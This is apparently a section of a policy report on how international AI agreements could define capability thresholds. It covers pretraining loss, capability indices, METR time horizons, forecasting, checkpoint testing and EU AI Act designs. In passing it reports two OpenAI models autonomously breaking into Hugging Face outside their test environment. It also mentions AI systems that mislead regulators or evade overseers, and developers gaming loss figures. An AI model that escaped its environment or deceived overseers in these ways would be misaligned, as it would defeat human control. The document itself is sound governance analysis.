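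Respondents supported capability thresholds but had strong doubts about how to apply them. They agreed that the limitations of existing evaluations make such thresholds hard to set and assess (1.21), and that the lack of agreed accounts of how harm would occur is another obstacle (1.06). They most wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify (1.56), and they also wanted international harmonisation (1.14). They firmly rejected letting AI companies alone choose the thresholds (−1.43), which is largely how capability thresholds are chosen today.

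The answers are a better guide to what specialists want than to what would work. Only 116 people completed the survey, and about 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France, so it reveals little about what China would accept. Schuett and colleagues also note that they did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool. The survey's definitions affect the results too. It included safeguards in a capability threshold, combining the finding that a system is dangerous with the response to that finding, while the worked clause keeps the two separate. In the survey's terms, an agreement that forbids a system outright is a red line, and respondents were more willing to let red lines decide whether development should pause (0.93) than to let capability thresholds do so (0.50).

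### What governments have agreed

In March 2024, prominent Western and Chinese scientists proposed five red lines for AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private conferences. Schuett and colleagues reproduce the list. Under the scientists' proposal, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. No system should take actions that unduly increase its power. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. No system should autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

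This is a valuable statement of shared concern between scientists from rival powers, but it is not yet a set of thresholds. The line on power concerns what a system does, so a regulator could apply it only after the system had acted or by predicting how it would tend to act. The line on weapons requires that help "substantially increase" an ability, but it does not specify whose ability or the baseline for comparison. The statement gives no figure for "serious financial losses". The line on copying comes closest to something two states could test, though they would have to agree on what counts as assistance when a person has supplied the computers and passwords.

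The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It leaves the choice of lines, and all five parts of each, to the governments.

Governments came closest to such a definition at the AI Seoul Summit. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a European Union representative recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, or from one with the capability or propensity to evade human oversight. The weapons wording specifies a task and a broad class of user, but no baseline, no level of success beyond "meaningfully" and no testing conditions. The ministers planned to identify thresholds with companies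 and researchers, and aimed to develop proposals before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the same day, described this more strongly, as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the ministerial statement.

No intergovernmental text of 2026 appears to contain an agreed capability threshold. Requests made that summer also suggest that none had been agreed. Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in the summer of 2026 to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Anthropic's July policy still recommended that countries try to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence. The closest thing to a binding capability threshold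 shared by several states is in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its legal definition refers to capability, but in practice the Act relies on the compute figure to presume that capability.

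## Pretraining loss, capability indices and time horizons as general measures

An agreement could instead tie its threshold to a fixed score for a system's general ability. Like a definition based on the frontier, this would spare negotiators from describing a biological attack step by step. The case for such a threshold grew stronger in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Those models fall below the compute threshold in the Californian and New York laws.

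| Measure | What testers score | Unit | When a developer can first know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Prediction of unseen text | Average surprise per token | During pretraining |
| Capability index | Results on many different tests | Points on a constructed scale | Once the model can take the tests, usually after all training |
| Time horizon | Success on tasks of known length | Minutes or hours of human work | After training, with the model connected to tools |

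### How pretraining loss works

A model in pretraining reads text one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to everything that could come next. The more probability it gives to the tokens that actually follow, the lower its loss. Over a text of *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability that it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the same calculation in words: look up the probability of each correct token, take the negative natural logarithm and average the results. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

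If a model predicting the two-token text "green tea" gives "green" a probability of 1/4 and then "tea" a probability of 1/2, the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.39 and 0.69. The loss is their average, 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.83. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

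Loss also measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that, with base-2 logarithms, each token's contribution to the loss is the smallest number of bits needed to store it for someone who has the same model. "Green" would take two bits and "tea" one. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it into a smaller file.

Du and colleagues (2024) found good evidence that loss tracks ability. In their experiments, models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and in how much text they were trained on. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular level. A threshold set just above that level would stop a developer before the ability appeared. But the models in these experiments shared a body of training data, an architecture and a method of splitting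 text into tokens, all of which usually differ between rival developers.

### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to set limits on themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor, so people should track progress in compression. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own losses, while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last two columns below are calculated from them, and the "typical probability" is a geometric mean.

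| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

The numbers for a chatbot from 2022 and a system that produces new mathematics differ by less than a quarter of a point, so an error of a few hundredths could put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

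*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Further limits would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and warns that developers may not be testing for them today. OpenAI staff soon added that this was not yet a specific proposal.

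*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss on OpenAI's curve barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then fell steeply up to GPT-6.2. Part of this may be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change, and it concedes that it had little held-out text to test on. That text is computer code, according to Raschka, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. But if the flat stretch is real, a limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly three years of progress, including the first reasoning models.

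### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most serious limitation of pretraining loss is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while the loss stays the same. Kaplan's examples combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better. Faisal and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the same numbers.

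| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal to the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a ban has to ensure that every model it permits is weak enough, which a high loss doesn't show.

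Kaplan also thinks developers could game the number by adjusting their training to make the measured loss worse without weakening the finished model, with almost no downside for them, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The format of the evaluation can also change the figure.

The remaining objection is that an agreement limiting only pretraining could make safety work harder, even though the limit is meant to allow more time for it. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

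Outsiders cannot reproduce Anthropic's index scores, but public data show a similar pattern. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It measured the loss of each model's pretrained base and fitted an equation that predicts the finished model's score on a public index from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without improvement in loss (95% interval 35 to 75%).

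If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov reasonably doubts that it carries over neatly. The 19 models come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, developers would move staff and chips to the later stages, and progress there could speed up.

Kaplan would keep sharing loss data but would base pacing on other measurements. Developers would report a capability score measured after all training, test directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and estimate how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures for models that the public cannot use. Kaplan links this to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait a set number of days after training before using a frontier-advancing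 model for AI research.

### Making developers' losses comparable

A common limit on pretraining loss requires developers to measure loss on the same scale, and the published losses are not measured that way. Anthropic and OpenAI each test on their own private text, and some text is easier to predict than other text. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves.

Models also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. GPT-3 had about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens, which lowers the average loss per token. Anthropic's tokenizer does this, as Davidmanheim notes, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any fixed limit than equally good models from OpenAI.

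For example, two models might predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with negative logarithms that add up to 200 (a byte stores one letter of English). If one developer's tokenizer cuts the passage into 200 tokens and the other's cuts it into 250, the losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is nearly as wide as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing new mathematics, although neither model is better. Dividing by the number of bytes instead gives both models a loss of 0.20 per byte.

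A shared test would therefore use one set of documents and score every model per byte. The documents would have to be newer than the models' training data, or a model might have memorised them. Ivanov did roughly this for open models, using three mixtures of newer text (web pages, code and miscellaneous) and correcting for the tokenizer. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture did not change the main result. This suggests negotiators would not have to argue for long over which documents to include, at least while no developer had a reason to do badly on them.

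Anyone can run such a test on a model with downloadable weights. For other models, the developer would have to run it on the raw pretrained model, which companies rarely release, or let an outsider do so.

### The AI Futures Project's assessment

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favours slowing it down, examined a simple version of OpenAI's idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). In this version, developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think it would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing AI.

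Pachocki had already named four difficulties: loss is hard to compare between laboratories, it isn't linked to tests a developer could act on, it doesn't measure progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues worry little about most of these. They say that a competent third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily, and that knowing exactly which loss is dangerous matters less to people who already want a slowdown. They worry more about progress outside pretraining, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even more capable systems despite the cap.

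One example of gaming is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but catching subtler versions would require reading the training code and data, and perhaps training the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Even an honest auditor might sometimes be unsure what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have sound technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which could also raise their measured loss.

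Larsen and colleagues worry most about unused algorithmic progress. A cap on loss stops developers from training better models but not from discovering how to. Over a year or two they would accumulate methods that nobody had yet applied at full scale. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capability could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the methods and use them in a country outside the agreement. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers this a reason to reject limits on model capability and instead cap the computation that companies use for research.

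The AI Futures Project still favours a cap because a temporary delay has value. The methods accumulated under a cap would make it harmful only if the damage from faster progress later outweighed the time gained, and governments or companies might lift the cap gradually or never. The group expects people to notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. It also thinks a first working standard would make further limits easier to add, including limits on research into pretraining methods. That last argument depends as much on politics as on loss, and a weak standard can also persuade legislators that they have dealt with the problem. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but judge it to be the smaller one.

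### Capability indices

A single test works as a general measure for only a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A threshold based on MMLU could not distinguish 2025 models from later ones.

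The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many tests so that new ones can take over from old ones. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different papers. In its usual form, a model of ability *C* that takes a test of difficulty *D* should achieve a score of

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. With *D* = 140 and *s* = 0.1, a model of ability 130 would score 27%, one of ability 140 would score 50%, and one of ability 150 would score 73%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the results on record. Models and tests then have positions on the same scale, so a test of difficulty 140 is one on which a model of ability 140 gets half marks.

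The method does not require every model to take every test, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. An old model may have taken only easy tests and a new one only hard tests. As long as some models in between took both, their results show how much harder the hard tests are. The size of a point is arbitrary, but the rate of progress gives it some meaning. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier rises by 16.6 points a year, and at that rate one point is about three weeks of progress.

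A capability index reflects gains from reinforcement learning, so it can show accelerations that a regulator watching only pretraining loss would have missed. The frontier on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), attributes that change to OpenAI's models and finds a similar one for Anthropic's in late 2025.

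The price is a later result. A finished model's index score is open to MIRI's objection that tests after training may come too late.

Two organisations can also use the same method and get different scales. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly its own. Few results connect Anthropic's tests to the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, as the reference page *Epoch AI* points out. States that wrote "150 points" into a treaty would need to specify whose tests the figure is based on, and what happens to it when someone adds tests and recalculates the scale.

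### Time horizons

METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, uses a unit that is easier to grasp. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though it may finish them in ten minutes.

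To find the horizon, METR fits a curve of success against task length. A simple version is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. A treaty would have to state the success rate as well as the length, since "can do four hours of work" and "can reliably do one hour of work" describe the same model.

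Like an index score, a time horizon can't be calculated until there is a model to test. It also requires people to do the tasks first, and timing enough of them on week-long projects is slow and expensive. METR has found that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Measuring in hours also suggests that a task's length determines whether a model succeeds, but the tests don't separate length from other causes of difficulty. Short tasks in METR's collection tend to be easy, such as a web search, while long ones tend to need specialist knowledge, such as programming a machine-learning system. The essay *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* therefore argues that the measure mixes the ability to keep going for a long time with coding skill and expertise. This matters little for judging whether a model can do long software projects, but a great deal for inferring from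 a four-hour horizon in software that it can also manage four hours of laboratory planning.

### From general ability to a specific danger

General scores and dangerous abilities tend to rise together, since a model that reasons better about code usually reasons better about chemistry too. Negotiators could use this correlation to calibrate a threshold. They would test many models directly for a dangerous ability, using a method such as the Frontier Model Forum's threat simulation with novices, and find the lowest index score at which any model provided substantial help. If that score was 145, they might require closer examination of every model above 140. Most developers would then need to run only the cheap general tests.

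This would work as long as new models resembled those in the calibration. A developer who removed virology from the training data might produce a model that scores 150 but knows little about pathogens. Another developer's model might score 135 but have been trained heavily on laboratory protocols. An index averages out such differences. If a model does much better on biology than its overall ability predicts, the excess is treated as error in the fit, although it is the most important part of the result for a regulator concerned with biological weapons.

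Loss is less closely tied to any particular danger. A model's average loss over millions of tokens barely changes if the model learns to predict a few thousand tokens about one pathogen. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the decision theorist and AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A drafter therefore cannot start from a danger and work out where to set the loss limit.

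But direct tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Pachocki argues for a general limit because the next models may have abilities for which no test exists, and a limit on general ability would make developers pause before reaching them. The limit would not identify the danger, however, so a state that wanted to continue could fairly ask what the pause was protecting it from.

General measures are most informative about a specific danger when that danger requires broad ability. Automated AI research involves writing software, running long experiments and deciding what to try next, so a time horizon on software and machine-learning tasks is fairly direct evidence about it. Kaplan still wants a separate measure of how much AI is actually accelerating research, because a company may have a highly capable model but too few chips to run its experiments.

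## The problem that capability is known only after training

MIRI would rather define thresholds by capability than by compute, and its main reason for settling on compute is timing. The argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can know what an AI system is able to do until a developer has trained it.
2. Once a dangerous system exists, it may be impossible to contain.
3. A capability threshold therefore cannot prevent the system it forbids, because regulators learn that a system has crossed it only when the system is already there.

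A compute threshold avoids this problem because developers know the size of a training run in advance. MIRI adds that knowing the size in advance makes accidental violations less likely. With a capability threshold, a company could cross the line unintentionally and find out only from tests after training.

The strength of this argument depends on what the rule forbids. Regulators can act between the end of training and release if the rule forbids releasing a dangerous system. But if it forbids creating one, a positive test means that someone has already broken the rule. The regulator can still order the developer to delete the system, but this only helps if nobody has copied it and it has not yet caused harm.

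### Harms that can come before the test

The claim that a dangerous system may be impossible to contain is strongest for a system that escapes human control. Such a system could act before release, during training, testing or use inside the company, so testing a finished model for this kind of harm is itself risky. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

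In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls it untenable to discover capabilities after training if malicious actors can steal the model. According to Belfield, no company at the time met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.

The risk of theft grows the longer a poorly protected model exists, and a test may take only a small part of that time. If thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a model's weights in a year, they have about a 0.8% chance during a four-week test. The developer can avoid most of the risk by deleting the model after the test or moving it to a much safer site. An agreement could go further and require strong security before training begins, whatever the model turns out to be able to do.

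The claim is weakest for misuse by customers. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen harms nobody while it stays on a secure server, and its developer can test it for months before offering it to the public. Publishing the weights is irreversible, but the developer chooses whether to do it, so a rule can require a test first. Using AI to speed up AI research is an intermediate case. A company may use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without releasing it, but the effects build up over weeks or months, which leaves some time for a test to be useful.

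### Forecasting from smaller models

If developers could predict a model's abilities before training it, a capability threshold could apply in advance, just as a compute threshold does. Forecasts of ordinary test scores have become fairly good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained a large set of models at Apple and fitted a simple curve for each of twelve common benchmarks:

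−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

Here *Q* is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing, *C* is training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants for that benchmark. If one model scores 50% and a second, trained with ten times as much compute, scores 60%, the curve predicts 69% for a model trained with a hundred times as much compute as the first.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted curves to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. They also note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a coding test from models trained with up to a thousand times less compute, although results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

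This is encouraging for a regulator who wants to predict how a larger version of a familiar model will do on a familiar test, but it helps much less with dangerous capabilities. The largest of the Apple models took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 250 times less than the European threshold, and the study covers only pretraining. More importantly, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The dangerous abilities that matter most to a regulator are those that every smaller model lacks. If all the smaller models fail at designing a pathogen, their scores fit a curve that starts to rise with the next training run as well as one that starts to rise only with a hundred times more compute. Developers can partly solve this by forecasting performance on easier steps of the same task, but someone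 then has to judge whether a model that succeeds at the steps can do the whole task.

Forecasts for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, are less precise. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on 38 existing models by using earlier results to predict later ones that had been withheld. Predicting scores directly from training compute gave a typical error of 12 points. The method they went on to use had a typical error of 9.5 points. It uses the release date to estimate how highly users will rate the best chatbots, then uses that rating to estimate the test score.

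| Test | Forecast for January 2026, simple setup | Forecast for January 2026, best public setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |

The two columns differ because of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup and 62% in the best public setup. Forecasters therefore have to predict both the model and what people will build around it. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the best guess for when agents would match human experts was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A regulator could use such a forecast to decide when to have tests ready, but could hardly use it to forbid a particular training run.

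MIRI makes the more basic objection that scaling laws predict a model's loss, which has no meaning until someone ties it to real-world abilities, and that they hold only while training methods and data quality stay fixed. Both are improving quickly. MIRI concedes that solid predictions might become possible if a halt effectively stopped that progress. Forecasting would then work best under an agreement that already restricted research, but a capability threshold would first have to work during an open race, when forecasts would be least reliable.

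### Testing during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and testers can examine these while the system is still weaker than it will be at the end. Belfield envisages independent evaluations throughout training. In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, public AI safety institutes would approve the intervals between tests.

The protection depends on those intervals and on how long each test takes. Suppose a 100-day training run has a checkpoint every ten days and each test takes a week. If the model acquires a dangerous ability just after day 30, the developer finds it by testing the day-40 checkpoint and gets the result on day 47, after training a dangerous system for 17 days. Pausing the run during each test would reduce this to ten days, but the nine pauses before the end of the run would add 63 days, during which very expensive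 chips would stand idle or do other work.

Ten days of reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability, as DeepSeek found with R1-Zero, while ten days of pretraining may add little. The intervals between tests should therefore be much shorter in the later stages of training. Testers who examine an early checkpoint also need to give it some of the later training and tools, or they will measure a raw text predictor and learn little about the finished product. An unexpected drop in pretraining loss is an early sign that something has changed, so tracking it can help testers decide when to run an extra test.

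Checkpoint tests answer much of MIRI's objection if danger rises gradually and the checkpoint cannot do harm during the test. They help less if a system can already recognise and evade its overseers by the time it is first tested for that ability. Like forecasts, they also miss dangers that nobody has written a test for.

### Leaving a margin

Engineers usually deal with late or imprecise measurement by acting well before the danger point. MIRI does this by setting its compute threshold well below today's frontier, because nobody knows how far above it the danger starts. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

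The same approach works with a capability threshold if negotiators can estimate where the danger starts. The trigger must be set below that level, with a margin that covers both how much a model could improve before the next test takes effect and how much a test could understate its ability. Suppose a danger begins at 150 points on a capability index, a model can gain 6 points between tests, and tests can understate ability by 5 points. The trigger should then be no higher than 139. If the frontier rises by 16.6 points a year, as Epoch AI estimates for its own index, developers would face restrictions about eight months before any model was dangerous.

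That is a modest sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe, but the 6-point figure depends on frequent checkpoints. Reinforcement learning can add far more than 6 points between one finished model and the next, as the step from GPT-4o to o1 showed. Regulators who tested only finished models would need a much wider margin, which would restrict many more harmless systems.

For a specific danger, the trigger could be an easier task that precedes the harmful one. An agreement might impose security requirements when novices can complete half of the steps towards a biological weapon with a model's help, and forbid further training when they can complete nearly all of them. This assumes that models gain abilities in the expected order. A specialised model might gain the harmful ability without the easier one, and an agreement cannot specify an easier task for a danger that nobody has described. MIRI's compute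 margin does not need such a description, but it is equally a guess about how far the threshold is from the danger.

### The European Union's combination

Several designs use both compute and capability, because compute is known early and capability matters more. Of these, only the EU's AI Act has the force of law. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe this as risk specific to the most advanced models and significant for the EU market.

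Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* quotes the definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The European threshold therefore moves as the most advanced models improve, as it does under other relative definitions. The test does not mention weapons, hacking or any other dangerous ability.

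If training a model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider must notify the European Commission. The duty arises once the provider knows that the model will meet the condition, which may be before training ends.

According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a provider can contest the classification in the notification itself by submitting evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. A provider who notifies early would have to base its case on forecasts and checkpoint evaluations, so their reliability matters even under a law whose initial test is compute.

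Designation is meant for models that the numerical threshold misses. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya adds the number of business and end users. The Commission's preliminary view is that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents. These criteria include evidence of both a model's ability and its reach. The number of users helps in judging how much harm a model might do, but it is known only after release, when MIRI's objection is strongest.

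An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025 acknowledged two problems with the compute threshold. Many models probably exceeded it, and DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The official proposed adjusting the threshold, supplementing it with benchmarks and designating models by capability. According to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. However, hundreds of models may exceed the threshold within a few years.

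The Commission does not appear to have used any of these remedies by early December 2026. LexisNexis reported that the internal note listing a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 also moved the criteria for systemic risk to a lower-priority list. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, but the copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu in September still had the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model below that figure.

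Enforcement has begun in other ways. The Commission's AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Such a small staff is a strong practical reason to keep a quick way of deciding which models to examine.

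### Treaty designs that combine the two

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty in which a compute threshold triggers audits and the results determine whether development may continue. The safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, and could add other measures to it. Their testers would have access to a model's inner workings, and would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. If they concluded that it did, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would also require audits of each developer's security, which are directly relevant to theft. Unlike the European system, the treaty is designed to stop a training run before it finishes. It would need the United States and China as members to be effective, and both would have to let public testers into their most advanced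 projects.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) rejects dangerous-capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because they cannot cover unknown ways for a system to fail. It instead proposes forbidding training above a compute threshold and using a broad set of general tests to decide when to move that threshold. Regulators would lower it when a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. For example, if a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now takes 2.5 × 10^24, the threshold would fall by a factor of four.

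| Design | What exceeding the compute threshold leads to | What capability evidence decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation and risk mitigation | Whether a provider escapes these duties, or a smaller model acquires them |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits at intervals during development | Whether development continues |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban on training | Where the compute threshold should lie next |

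Recalibration only holds the permitted level of ability roughly constant, so regulators don't have to decide which score is dangerous. It still lags by at least one model, because regulators can detect an efficiency gain only after someone has trained a more efficient system, and only if they test models below the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that a substantial safety margin is necessary and leave open which tests to use. The size of the margin depends partly on how often regulators review the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, an annual review needs a tenfold margin for efficiency gains alone, while a review every three months needs a factor of about 1.8.

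### How low to set the first filter

When compute determines which models are tested, a lower threshold catches more of the dangerous ones, but testing costs more. Suppose developers train 1,000 models, ten of which have a dangerous capability. With a high compute threshold, 50 models are tested, including eight of the ten. With a lower one, 200 are tested, including all ten. If the tests catch 90% of the dangerous models they are given and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, then on average the high threshold leads to about seven dangerous models caught and two harmless ones wrongly flagged. The lower threshold leads to about nine caught and nine or ten wrongly flagged.

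| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 50 | 200 |
| Dangerous models among them | 8 | 10 |
| Dangerous models caught, on average | 7.2 | 9 |
| Dangerous models missed | 2.8 | 1 |
| Harmless models flagged | 2.1 | 9.5 |

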